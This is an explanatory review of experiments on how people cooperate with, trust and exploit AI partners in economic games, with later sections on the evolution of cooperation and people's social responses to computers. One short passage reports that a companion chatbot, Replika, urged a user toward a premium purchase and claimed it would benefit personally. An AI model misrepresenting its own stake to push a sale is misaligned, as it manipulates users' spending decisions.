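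In Chicken, however, more people cooperated with the AI than in 2019. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to a weaker tendency to exploit the AI and partly to a general increase in caution and cooperation during the pandemic. They could not separate the two effects directly because everyone in these four experiments faced an AI, so there was no new group facing humans for comparison.

The ninth experiment used the Reciprocity game, in which the second player can do the first a favour with no prospect of extra profit. Nearly all first players made the opening move that allowed this, which makes sense only if they expected the favour. Among those who received it, 43% of those with a human partner returned it, compared with 22% of those with an AI partner. The rest took all four stars, which earned them an extra dollar. Only 100 people reached this final choice, so the gap of 21 percentage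 points is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 3 to 39 points).

These results also make it unlikely that people treat machines as just another group of outsiders. Earlier research on the same games found that people cooperate less with members of other groups because they expect less cooperation from them. Karpus and colleagues' participants did not expect less cooperation from AI than from humans.

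Bazazi et al. found similar motives in the United Kingdom in July 2023. They had 402 people play the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners labelled as humans or bots, and predict each partner's choice. People cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with bots 49%, a difference that chance could explain. But exploitation, in which people defected while expecting their partner to cooperate, made up 40.6% of defections against bots and 29.5% of defections against humans. As a share of all decisions, exploitation rose from about 14% with humans to 21% with bots, while defection by people who expected defection fell from about 34% to 30%. These changes largely cancelled out, so the overall cooperation rates don't show the difference in motives.

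People who defect against a partner they expect to defect may, however, have motives other than distrust. Some would have defected whatever they expected, and others may have predicted defection to excuse their own choice. Bazazi et al. also gave eight of each participant's ten partners a gender label. Exploitation made up the largest share of defections against bots labelled female, so people's motives can depend on details unrelated to how a machine plays.

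### Guilt

After each game, Karpus and colleagues asked participants how guilty they felt about the result, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very). In the Reciprocity game, people who had taken everything from a kind AI felt much less guilty than people who had done so to a kind human. In the American trust game and prisoner's dilemma, people who exploited a cooperative partner gave average ratings of 0.7 for an AI and 1.5 for a human, so guilt was mild even when the partner was human.

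These averages probably understate the difference in guilt, because they include only people who exploited their partner. Only a quarter of second players in the trust game exploited a human, and these were presumably the people least prone to guilt. Two-thirds exploited the AI, and they must include many who would have shared with a human. Yet those who exploited a human reported more guilt than those who exploited the AI.

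Low guilt may lead people to exploit machines, or people may take a machine's money first and then decide that machines do not matter. Participants gave their ratings after the game, so the ratings cannot establish which came first.

Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people feel less need to reciprocate when a machine cooperates. A person who cooperates has resisted a temptation, so a partner may feel obliged to make a similar sacrifice, whereas a machine may seem only to be following its program. Participants' written reasons fit this idea. Those who cooperated with the AI were more likely to mention their own interests, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to mention mutual benefit. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* makes a related distinction between responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate. People may well respond to a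 machine's actions without feeling that obligation.

### Japan and the United States

Algorithm exploitation may depend on where people live. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments, and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games in 2019. They predicted that people in Japan would exploit AI too, though perhaps less than Americans did.

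In the Japanese prisoner's dilemma, 42% of players cooperated with the AI and 41% with a human. In the trust game, 56% of second players shared with the AI and 66% with a human, but chance could explain the difference. The next table compares these second players with the Americans and the British participants whom Upadhyaya and Galizzi tested with the same payoffs. The last column shows how many points a machine earns on average if it trusts. It would get 30 points if it stopped instead.

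| Country | Shared with a human | Shared with a machine | Gap | Trusting machine's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% | 41 points | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 58% | 42% | 16 points | 29 |
| Japan | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 39 |

A machine that trusted people would therefore have profited in Japan, roughly broken even in the United Kingdom and lost money in the United States.

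Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation as absent in Japan, but their data cannot establish that. Across both games, among people in Japan who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. A study of this size would have only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap that large. There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States. In the trust game, the odds that an American second player shared were 0.17 times as high with an AI as with a human. In Japan, the ratio was 0.65, and the difference between the countries is too large to be plausibly due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the difference is in the same direction but is not statistically reliable.

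The British results weaken the case for a divide between Japan and the West. Their odds ratio, about 0.52, is inside the Japanese 95% confidence interval (0.33 to 1.28) and outside the American one (0.08 to 0.34). The United States may be the unusual country, at least in this game. Upadhyaya and Galizzi recruited and paid their participants differently, so the comparison is rough.

Japanese participants also felt guiltier than Americans after exploiting an AI, with an average guilt rating of 2.5 compared with 0.7. They felt about as guilty when the partner was an AI as when it was a human. They were also angrier, more disappointed and less happy than the Americans. Karpus and colleagues checked whether people in the two countries used the scale differently, and found that in games where both players cooperated, Japanese participants gave extreme ratings as readily as Americans did.

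Guilt may therefore deter people in Japan from exploiting machines, but the evidence is only a correlation. When Karpus and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and other characteristics, the effect of partner type on guilt no longer differed reliably between the countries. Higher guilt also did not go with less exploitation across the two countries. Japanese participants felt guiltier about exploiting an AI (2.5) than Americans felt about exploiting a human (1.5), yet 44% of Japanese second players exploited the AI and only 25% of American second players exploited a human. To show that guilt is the cause, researchers would need to raise or lower it before people choose and see whether sharing changes.

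"Culture" in this study means only country of residence. Evidence is mixed for the popular explanation that Japanese traditions of animism and Buddhism allow objects to have souls. One earlier study found that people in Japan are more likely than Americans to believe robots can feel emotions, but a review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and Korea view robots less positively than people in several Western countries do. Karpus and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, such as greater concern for reputation or a greater tendency to imagine a human benefiting from the machine's earnings.

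The two groups also played more than two years apart, and a pandemic began in between. Timing cannot easily explain the trust game result, since Americans still exploited the AI in that game in 2020. But comparing two countries cannot show which of their many differences matters.

### Distrust of ChatGPT

The best evidence for the distrust hypothesis comes from Dvorak and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT, which found almost the reverse of the American pattern. People were much less willing to send money to ChatGPT than to a human, but returned nearly as much to it. Their choices also implied a weaker belief in ChatGPT's kindness (an index of 0.61, against 0.66 for humans). When asked directly, they rated ChatGPT as less trustworthy and cooperative (2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.25 for humans).

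Participants thus expected a slightly more selfish partner, but hardly a ruthless one. They also said they cared less about equality when ChatGPT made the other player's decision (2.99 against 3.26), a larger gap than the one in trustworthiness. Dvorak and colleagues consider a general lack of trust the most natural explanation for their results, but acknowledge that they cannot identify the mechanism. The participants' ratings suggest that distrust and weaker concern for fairness both played a part.

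Other evidence suggests that people think well of language models as opponents. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a number-guessing game called a beauty contest. Each of three players chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average won £3. If everyone picks 50, the target is about 33. If everyone foresees this and picks 33, the target falls to 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. A low choice therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason many steps ahead.

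The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against the AI models ChatGPT and Claude. Three chose zero against humans, and eleven did so against the models. Six of the eleven explained that the models could reason their way to zero. Four mentioned cooperation, because the players would split the prize if everyone chose zero.

The claim that people expect cooperation from language models therefore rests on four students. The game is also a poor test of that claim, because the prize is fixed at £3 and players can't increase it by working together. The evidence that people expect rationality is broader but also uncertain. The students always played against humans before the models, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the models because they had had more time to think. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session that began with the human version of this game,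 the difference in average choices shrank to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The students also overestimated the models, both of which picked 50.

Expecting language models to be rational does not mean trusting them. A rational player who cares only about money defects in the prisoner's dilemma and keeps everything in the trust game. Someone who sees ChatGPT as this kind of player has good reason both to choose zero in a beauty contest and not to send it money. Barak and Costa-Gomes's main finding is therefore compatible with the distrust that Dvorak and colleagues observed.

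### Does the type of machine explain the difference?

The type of machine could explain why people distrusted ChatGPT but not the AI in the earlier experiments. In 2019 and 2020, Karpus and colleagues' participants had to imagine unnamed software, and many read that it weighed outcomes much as people do. Dvorak and colleagues told participants about ChatGPT and showed them examples of its output. Participants who found ChatGPT's decisions harder to predict made choices that reduced earnings more when they faced it, as one would expect if uncertainty about the machine increases distrust.

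But the experiments differ in other ways. When ChatGPT's involvement was disclosed, Dvorak and colleagues asked participants to choose for a human and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have encouraged people to distinguish between them. Bazazi et al. also had each person play with both kinds of partner, after ChatGPT had become famous, and found no extra distrust of bots, so repeated comparison and the arrival of ChatGPT are not enough to produce distrust on their own. Their instructions may have mattered more, because they described the bots as having learned partly by watching humans play. To isolate the machine's effect, researchers would have to keep the game and instructions the same, change only whether the partner is a simple program or a language model, and ask people what they expect.

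People cooperated readily with a newer language model, at least when they could talk to it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, most of them with GPT-5.2. When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated with the model 85% of the time, about 8 percentage points more than with a human. The model opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games, so participants had many chances to exploit it. Most did not, but when cooperation broke down, the human was almost always the first to defect.

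Self-interest is enough to explain this restraint. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average. Over five rounds, a player would earn 150 points if both sides always cooperated, at 30 points a round. A player who always defected would earn 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later one once the model retaliated, for a total of 105. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants to predict the model's moves or include human pairs playing without chat. Their results therefore cannot show whether people trust newer models more, or would exploit them in a single encounter.

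The experiments also differ in who received the machine's winnings. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, a human participant kept whatever ChatGPT earned, whereas in Karpus and colleagues' original trust game, no human lost anything when a second player took all 100 points. This could explain why people exploited the unnamed AI so much more than ChatGPT, even if they felt the same about the two machines.

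## Does it matter whether a person receives what the machine earns?

People share much more with a machine when they know that its earnings go to a person. A computer cannot spend money, so a participant who "gives" it a dollar is either giving the dollar to a stranger through the machine or, in effect, leaving it with the experimenters. Two studies can therefore measure different things even if they use the same game and program.

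People generally think money means little to a machine. In a survey that von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) cite in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, 299 people rated how much humans and machines need or desire money, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for humans and 26 for machines. But the same people gave an average rating of 65 when asked whether machines can behave as if they desire money if programmed to.

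### Naming a beneficiary

To find out how much this ambiguity matters, von Schenk and colleagues read the instructions of 160 earlier experiments. They found five ways of handling the machine's earnings, and 132 experiments told participants nothing about the earnings. They then tried all five in one online experiment with 1,198 Americans, of whom 899 made decisions. A sixth group played with another person.

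| What participants learned | Earlier experiments | Generous choices in the new experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is a person | – | 29.9% |
| An uninvolved person gets the machine's earnings | 7 | 24.3% |
| The machine's programmer gets them | 2 | 23.5% |
| Nothing | 132 | 14.5% |
| The machine keeps them | 14 | 13.4% |
| No one gets them | 5 | 9.4% |

Some participants played a dictator game. Others moved second in a game whose first player had already treated them kindly or unkindly. Everyone made 30 choices between a selfish split and a more generous one, and the experimenters paid out one at random. The team trained the machine on the choices of the human pairs, so it imitated human first movers.

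In the dictator game, people were almost twice as willing to share when an uninvolved person received the machine's earnings as when they had no information about who received them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. Across both games, the rate rose from 14.5% to 24.3%. People still shared about six percentage points less through a machine than directly with a person, although a person got the money either way. This gap is less certain than the larger ones because only about 150 people made decisions in each group.

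It made no reliable difference whether the beneficiary was the programmer, who had done some work, or a stranger, who had done none. The programmer was one of the experimenters, and the money went into the research budget. Money that no one receives also stays with the researchers. The cash therefore ended up in much the same place either way, yet people made generous choices 23.5% of the time when the programmer was the beneficiary and 9.4% when there was none, so they were responding to the description of a person who would gain.

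When the instructions didn't specify what happened to the machine's earnings, people behaved about as selfishly as when the machine kept them. When asked afterward what happened to the money, 42% of this group said nobody received it. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 new people who did not play, and only 18% gave that answer. The new group was also much more likely to think the experimenter kept the money (21% versus 4%).

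Players thus tended to believe what made selfishness look harmless. But they gave their answers after choosing, so some may have chosen selfishly for other reasons and adopted the belief later as an excuse. Either way, when experimenters don't say who receives the machine's earnings, people probably appear less generous to machines than they would be if they knew that someone gained. This omission could explain part of the large gap in generosity that Zhou and colleagues found in their pooled experiments.

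### How much must a player dislike being ahead?

A model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 shows why the beneficiary matters so much. They assumed that people care about their own money but also dislike inequality, and usually dislike being behind more than being ahead. With two players, a person's satisfaction is

U = own money − α × (amount by which she is behind) − β × (amount by which she is ahead)

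The second player in Karpus and colleagues' trust game chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with 0 for her partner. If she shares, the two are equal and U is 70. If she takes everything, she is 100 points ahead and U is 100 − 100β. Sharing therefore gives her a higher U when β is above 0.3. Her dislike of being behind, α, does not affect her choice because she is never behind.

If she thinks a machine partner's earnings count for nothing, there is no one for her to be ahead of, so the β term disappears and she takes 100 rather than 70. She might instead reason that the machine ends up with nothing whatever she does. Then sharing gives her 70 − 70β and taking gives her 100 − 100β, so taking is still better for any β below 1. Someone with a β of 0.5 would therefore share with a person but take everything from a machine, without any change in her values.

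In the model, a convenient doubt about whether a person gets the machine's money can also be enough to stop a player from sharing, even if she isn't certain that nobody does. Suppose she puts the chance that a person gets it at p. Her expected penalty for being ahead falls to 100βp, so she shares only if β is above 0.3/p. If p is one half, β must exceed 0.6. If p is below 0.3, β must exceed 1, and a player with a β that high would throw away her own money just to reduce her lead.

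Von Schenk and colleagues estimated β, the strength of people's dislike of being ahead, from their participants' choices. It averaged 0.35 with a human partner and about 0.25 with a machine whose earnings went to a person. In the other three groups it was between −0.01 and 0.05. People who were ahead would give up about 53 pence to raise a human partner's earnings by £1, about 31 pence if the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a person, and at most 5 pence if there was no known beneficiary. Dislike of being behind hardly changed with the partner.

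Their model adds a term for reciprocity, which raises the weight a player puts on the partner's earnings after the partner makes a kind move. With a human partner this term was 0.13, which brought the total weight to 0.48, well above the threshold of 0.3. Without a known beneficiary, the total was at most about 0.06. On these averages, a typical second player would repay a person's trust but keep everything when the partner is a machine that earns for nobody, which is what most of Karpus and colleagues' American participants did.

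People shared slightly less through a machine than directly, and a weaker social norm may explain why. Inequality aversion cannot, because the payoffs were the same. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes a model in which a person who cooperates less than the norm requires feels psychological discomfort that grows with the square of the shortfall. If people feel that they owe a machine's beneficiary a little less than they owe a partner they deal with directly, the same selfish choice falls less far short of the norm and causes less discomfort. For example, halving the shortfall would cut the discomfort to a quarter.

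### Exploitation when a person does lose

People sometimes exploit a machine even when they know it plays on a person's behalf. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people in a laboratory play prisoner's dilemmas either with other humans or with an artificial agent that behaved like a human and played on a person's behalf. In single-round games, whether the partner was a human or the agent did not affect how likely people were to cooperate. In games repeated for a limited number of rounds, people cooperated less with the agent. They were also more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate, which is how Karpus and colleagues define exploitation.

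This result is compatible with that of von Schenk and colleagues because the two experiments answer different questions. Von Schenk and colleagues varied who received the machine's earnings, while Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared humans with an agent that always had a beneficiary. Having a beneficiary could have prevented much of the exploitation in the second experiment without eliminating it, just as a gap of about six points remained in the first. To measure the beneficiary's effect in repeated games, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues would have needed another group whose agent earned for no one.

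The single-round results agree rather well. In the prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues used, a player who expects cooperation faces the same choice as the second player in their trust game: 70 each, or 100 for themselves and 0 for the other player. When a real person stands to lose the 70, inequality aversion applies again, so the gap should shrink, and it apparently did.

Repetition must then add something. People read about the beneficiary once, at the start, and may stop thinking about that person as they react to the agent's moves over many rounds. They may also avoid betraying humans because they expect anger or hurt feelings, which they may not expect from an agent even if it retaliates in the same way. Good timing also brings larger gains in a repeated game, where a player can build up cooperation and then defect first. An experimenter could test the first explanation by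 naming the beneficiary again before every round.

The kind of beneficiary may matter too. In 2020, some of Karpus and colleagues' participants learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and they still exploited it in the trust game. People may be less likely to think of a particular person losing money when the beneficiary is an institution than when it is "another participant". The small gap in money returned to ChatGPT in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment fits this idea, because a fellow participant received the money.

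### Gifts to robots and rocks

People give money even to a picture of a robot, so they don't give only for the sake of a human beneficiary. Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee (2026), in *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, showed 451 students in India and the Netherlands pictures of 18 commercial robots, including the robot dog Aibo, the human-like Sophia and several industrial machines. For each robot, the students decided how much of ₹250 or €10 to give it.

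The students gave the robot about 48% of the money when it was imaginary and about 35% when it was real, with the experimenters paying out one of the 18 decisions. In a final version, also with real money, the students first answered whether they wanted to give the robot anything. They said yes only 39% of the time, and the average gift, counting refusals as zero, fell to 18%. The two countries did not differ reliably once the researchers accounted for how people saw the robots.

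Dev and colleagues point out that 35% is close to the 30% or so that people give other humans. But their study had no human recipients, so they could not measure a machine penalty. Many students also stopped giving when a yes-or-no question made refusal an explicit option, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to benefit robots. Asking people how much to give suggests that they should give something. The pictured robots had no use for the money in any version of the study.

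The drop in giving when money is real rather than imaginary, by contrast, probably has little to do with robots. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 1,195 people played ordinary dictator games. Real money did not make people more selfish when they had £1 to divide, but it did in a second experiment with £5. Many people who read the usual instructions for an imaginary payment expected real money anyway, so such comparisons may understate the effect of real money.

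Students gave more to some robots than to others. How much they liked a robot best predicted how much they gave it, while how human it seemed and how much they would let it help at home were weaker predictors. This suggests that the gifts were not just a habit of answering the experimenter's question. But the students in the Dutch and Indian comparison rated each robot just before deciding what to give it, and Dev and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may have prompted them to reward the robots they liked.

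*Human versus robot recipients in dictator games*, a thesis from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, supplies the missing comparison with four studies that varied the recipient among humans, robots, computers and objects with no social qualities. When giving had a real cost, people treated robots the same as rocks and very differently from humans. Gifts to nonhuman recipients clustered at zero and at half, as if people decided whether the rule about sharing applied and then followed or ignored it. Dev and colleagues' last experiment fits this pattern. People gave in 39% of cases and the average across all cases was 18%, so those who gave handed over nearly half.

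### Confusion

Some people may give money to computers because they misunderstand the game, and the same mistake would then explain part of what looks like kindness between humans. Confusion is suspected most in the public goods game, where a player gets back only 50 cents of every dollar she contributes. If the other members are computers that gain nothing, contributing only loses her money, yet people still contribute. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, found that most players showed signs of confusion when grouped with computers.

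Wang and colleagues (2024) disputed this. They required participants to answer a quiz correctly before continuing, and afterward counted only 2.5% to 4% as misunderstanding the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that 74% of the participants in one of the two experiments still got another basic question wrong, which was whether a player's most profitable contribution in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but someone who imagines that her contribution will influence theirs within the round could think it does. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer questions, so they could not show that their long quiz had removed the confusion.

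Confusion does not fully explain why people give money to computers. In *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers*, Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) found that honest and fair-minded people give more to both humans and computers. In an earlier summary, *Kindly Confused?* (2021), the team argued that if social traits predict gifts to computers, researchers cannot treat those gifts as pure error. Subtracting them from gifts to humans to measure real kindness would then remove some of that kindness too.

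The amount of confusion probably depends on the game. A choice between two listed splits is much easier to understand than a shared pot. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, only 3% to 5% of choices were generous when no person benefited and giving did not increase the players' combined earnings. The team attributes these choices to confusion or to a wish to look good to the experimenter. Some people may also sensibly give to a computer to be fair to the researchers, because they believe the experimenter keeps the machine's money. About a fifth of the people who only read instructions that didn't say who received the money believed this.

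### Is exploiting a machine wrong?

Suppose that a machine feels nothing and that no one receives its earnings. In Karpus and colleagues' game, where each point was worth two cents, a player who took 100 points instead of sharing and getting 70 gained 60 cents. Only the researchers were worse off, because they paid the extra money. On this view, people are right to feel as little guilt as they report after exploiting a machine, and those who share are applying a fairness rule where it has no purpose.

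This argument for exploitation works because nothing on the other side matters morally, so it covers only cases in which no person loses. Profit alone is not enough, since taking all 100 points from a person is just as profitable and most people think that unfair.

In traffic, the example Karpus and colleagues use, a person often does receive what the machine earns. According to an LMU press release, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, drivers would give way to another human but not to a self-driving car. This prediction is extrapolated from games played on a screen, not from observations of drivers. If it is right, passengers in self-driving cars would wait longer at junctions. Even an empty car may be on its way to collect someone or have a line of human drivers behind it, and a driver who refuses to let it in cannot see who is being delayed.

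The loss is even clearer when an agent acts on a person's behalf. If a tenant lets a language model negotiate her rent, a landlord who exploits the model's willingness to compromise takes her money. In the trust game, a second player who exploits such an agent gains 30 points and the owner loses 70, just as if she had made the trusting move herself. The machine's lack of feeling does not excuse this, because the owner, who does have feelings, bears the loss.

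People don't fully follow this reasoning. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States how socially appropriate various decisions were when a person made them and when a language model made them on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for choosing the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they thought the shared norm was. They rated it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer in the ultimatum game than to reject the same offer from a human, although a rejection leaves the person behind the machine with nothing. People may not act on this norm much, since in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment the lowest offer that participants would accept was nearly the same from ChatGPT as from a human.

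The norm has some merit. Niszczota and Antoniou note that people can use machines to avoid blame for a mean offer, and rejecting the offer denies those people the benefit. But this reason applies only to mean offers, so it does not justify taking everything from an agent that has just made a generous one.

The question is hardest when a company owns the machine and users know little about where the money goes. When von Schenk and colleagues asked a newly created Replika, a companion chatbot, whether to buy its premium version, its replies encouraged the purchase and indicated that the chatbot itself would benefit. ChatGPT's replies to the same question made no recommendation and included a statement that the chatbot would not personally benefit, but did not mention that OpenAI would earn the money. Many people think it fair to drive a hard bargain with a company, and driving one with the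 company's chatbot may be no worse. But the user is still bargaining with the company's owners, perhaps at the expense of its staff or other customers, so she cannot justify it on the grounds that the chatbot feels nothing.

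## Why would minds that evolved among people respond socially to machines?

Human social feelings evolved in interactions with other living beings, but a machine that talks or makes offers can trigger some of them. In the 1990s, researchers thought this happened automatically in everyone. Later experiments suggest that it depends on the machine, how used to it people are, and which feeling is involved. People get about as angry at an unfair machine as at an unfair person, but they feel much less guilty about treating a machine badly.

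### How cooperation can evolve

A cooperator gives up some fitness, c, to increase someone else's fitness by b. Fitness is roughly the number of offspring an individual leaves. In a mixed population, defectors receive help without giving any, so they leave more offspring and cooperators eventually die out. Yet Nowak (2006) points out in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* that a population made up only of cooperators would have the highest average fitness. Cooperation can therefore last only if some mechanism directs help toward those who give it.

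Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, showed how helping could evolve between unrelated individuals. If two individuals meet repeatedly, each can choose to help only if the other has helped before. This is called direct reciprocity, and some birds seem to practise it. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment in which 32 pairs of flycatchers could help drive an owl away from either of two neighbouring pairs, only one of which had helped them earlier. Thirty helped the pair that had helped them, two stayed at their own nest, and none helped the other pair.

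The condition for direct reciprocity is easy to derive from the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma that *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes. In each round, both players decide whether to pay c to give the other b. Suppose that after every round there is a chance w of another, so that games last 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two players who both use tit for tat earn b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. Someone who always defects against tit for tat gets b in the first round and nothing afterward. Cooperating therefore pays when

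(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

If helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to the partner, and the partner helps first but stops if the help isn't returned, cooperating earns more than defecting only when the chance of meeting again is above one third. With a chance of one half, games last two rounds on average, and a cooperator earns 4 while a defector earns 3. With a chance of one fifth, the cooperator earns only 2.5 and the defector still earns 3.

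Under tit for tat, one accidental defection starts a long series of retaliations. Nowak describes a more generous version that forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, where c is what a cooperator gives up and b is what the other player gains. If b is three times c, it forgives two defections in three.

Reputation can support cooperation between individuals who never meet again. People who hear that someone is helpful are more likely to help that person in turn. Nowak gives a similar rule for this indirect reciprocity: the probability of knowing someone's reputation must exceed c/b. Indirect reciprocity requires people to keep track of how others treat one another, and they need language to spread reputations by gossip. Nowak thinks selection for indirect reciprocity and language played a decisive part in the evolution of human intelligence.

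People can also choose whom to deal with. Baumard, André and Sperber argue in *A mutualistic approach to morality* that humans evolved a sense of fairness because they competed to be chosen as partners. Those who offered too little lost their partners to more generous rivals, and those who offered too much were easy to exploit, so the best strategy was to share burdens and benefits equally. This would explain why people care about the size of a share as well as whether they get one.

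None of these mechanisms gives people much reason to be kind to an ordinary machine. A digital assistant may deal with the same person every day, but it usually helps a rude user as much as a polite one, and it doesn't warn other assistants about rude users or leave them for nicer ones. A bot that retaliates can give people a reason to cooperate. In Anwar and Georgalos's games with GPT-5.2, the chance of another round was 80%. With the payoffs they used, cooperating with a partner that plays tit for tat earns more than always defecting if that chance is above 35%.

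The same mechanisms also give people no reason to cooperate with an anonymous human in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, yet nearly half do. One explanation is that natural selection gave people feelings rather than a habit of calculating w and c/b. Trivers argued that gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion, anger at cheats and some aspects of guilt are adaptations that regulate reciprocal help. People may act on these feelings even when nobody can return the favour.

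### The mismatch argument

Feelings that were useful in one environment may be triggered by the wrong things in another. The Stanford communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass applied this idea to computers in the 1990s. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, sets out their reasoning. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures, and mostly other humans, showed rich social behaviour, so people evolved fast, automatic reactions to it and had no need to check whether the source was alive. Computers began to give similar signals only a few decades ago, too recently for people to have evolved a separate reaction. A computer that praises someone's work should therefore get some of the response a person would.

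Nass and colleagues called the claim that people respond socially to computers "Computers Are Social Actors", or CASA. They distinguished these responses from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief that a thing has human qualities. A user could sincerely deny that a computer has feelings and still be polite to it. Reeves and Nass thought that disbelief takes effort, and wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic." They also claimed that age, knowledge and experience made no difference to these responses.

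One objection to the idea that social reactions are fully automatic is that people treat machines differently once they think about what a machine is. Participants in most of the money games read the rules, answered test questions and had time to decide, and many then kept more for themselves when the partner was a machine. If the reactions were fully automatic, a label should hardly matter when the human and the machine make the same move, but in Upadhyaya and Galizzi's experiment the machine label reduced sharing by about 16 percentage points.

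But a partner in such a game has no face and says nothing, so the games barely test a theory about reactions to social signals. People may also react socially at first and correct themselves afterward. If so, they should treat machines more like people when they have to choose quickly than when something makes them stop and think. The students in a study by Dev and colleagues did give robots less after a yes-or-no question, but they might have given people less too.

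### Polite to a desktop computer?

The best-known CASA experiment, from 1994, deliberately used a desktop computer with few human traits. It had no picture or voice, and its text referred to it as "this computer" rather than "I". The computer presented each participant with 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on the first date, and then gave a 12-question test. It marked eight answers as correct and praised its own teaching.

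Participants then rated the session on a list of adjectives such as "helpful", "friendly" and "competent". Some typed their ratings into the computer that had taught them, and others used an identical one in the next room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the teaching computer and 4.5 on the other. People tend to give kinder feedback when the person being judged asks for it than when a third party does, and participants seemed to treat the computer the same way. Ratings on the teaching computer also varied less between participants, which Nass and colleagues took as a sign of white lies.

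Each group had only ten people, and the difference corresponds to an effect size (g) of about 1.5, which is very large for a social courtesy. Small experiments with striking results often overestimate the effect.

Heyselaar repeated the procedure in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 on both computers, and the answers varied equally in the two groups. With this many participants, the results rule out a politeness effect larger than about 0.3, and therefore one close to the original, but a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

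Heyselaar suggests that Stanford students treated computers politely in 1994 because social behaviour from a computer was new to them. They used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing. Experiments with other machines seem to show a similar pattern. Researchers found social reactions to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Other studies followed people for several weeks. Children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage disappeared after three weeks. People who talked to a chatbot as a possible friend found it less likeable and believable with each conversation.

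Novelty is a plausible explanation, but Heyselaar did not test it, since everyone in the new experiment used a familiar kind of computer. The dates don't fit perfectly either, because chatbots that could hold a conversation were not common in 2003. Heyselaar also mentions that people today may assume all computers share data over the internet. If so, participants may have been polite on both machines because they thought the teaching computer could find out what they had said on the other one. The new participants were also Dutch, unlike the original ones, and may have cared less about a lesson on American dating habits.

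The result still refutes the strongest version of CASA. Brains did not evolve noticeably between 1994 and 2022, so a reaction fixed by evolution should have survived. People must be able to learn which machines deserve courtesy. Heyselaar goes further and warns that people may stop treating chatbots and robots as social within a generation. That is much less certain, because a chatbot that jokes, apologises and remembers a user's name gives off many more social signals than a desktop computer that avoids the word "I", and people may not get used to it as easily.

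### What guilt, anger and gratitude do

Emotions provide a more detailed test of the evolutionary account, because each one should respond to a particular event. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, describe what they think the main ones are for:

- **Gratitude** arises when a partner seems to care about one's welfare more than expected. It makes a person value the partner more, which strengthens the relationship.
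- **Anger** arises when a partner seems to care too little. It pushes the partner to do better, through threats to withdraw help or to cause harm.
- **Guilt** arises when a person has cared too little about someone valuable. It stops the person from doing further harm and motivates apologies and repayment.

Contentment and frustration differ from these because they concern only whether things went well for oneself, so a person can be frustrated even with a jammed door.

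Schniter and colleagues had 387 people, mostly students, play Berg and colleagues' version of the trust game, with $10 for the first player. The second player was a person, a robot acting alone, or a robot acting for a person who made no decisions and kept whatever the robot did not return. Participants knew that the robot was a program that chose at random from the amounts real people had returned after receiving the same sum.

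Players who moved first trusted all three partners about equally, sending an average of $6.01 to a person, $6.11 to a robot acting alone and $6.18 to a robot acting for someone. The experiment could have missed a difference of up to about a dollar, but the result agrees with the near-zero gap in behavioural trust that Zhou and colleagues found in their pooled data. Participants may have trusted the robot because it copied how other students had behaved, which made sending it money a bet on those students' behaviour.

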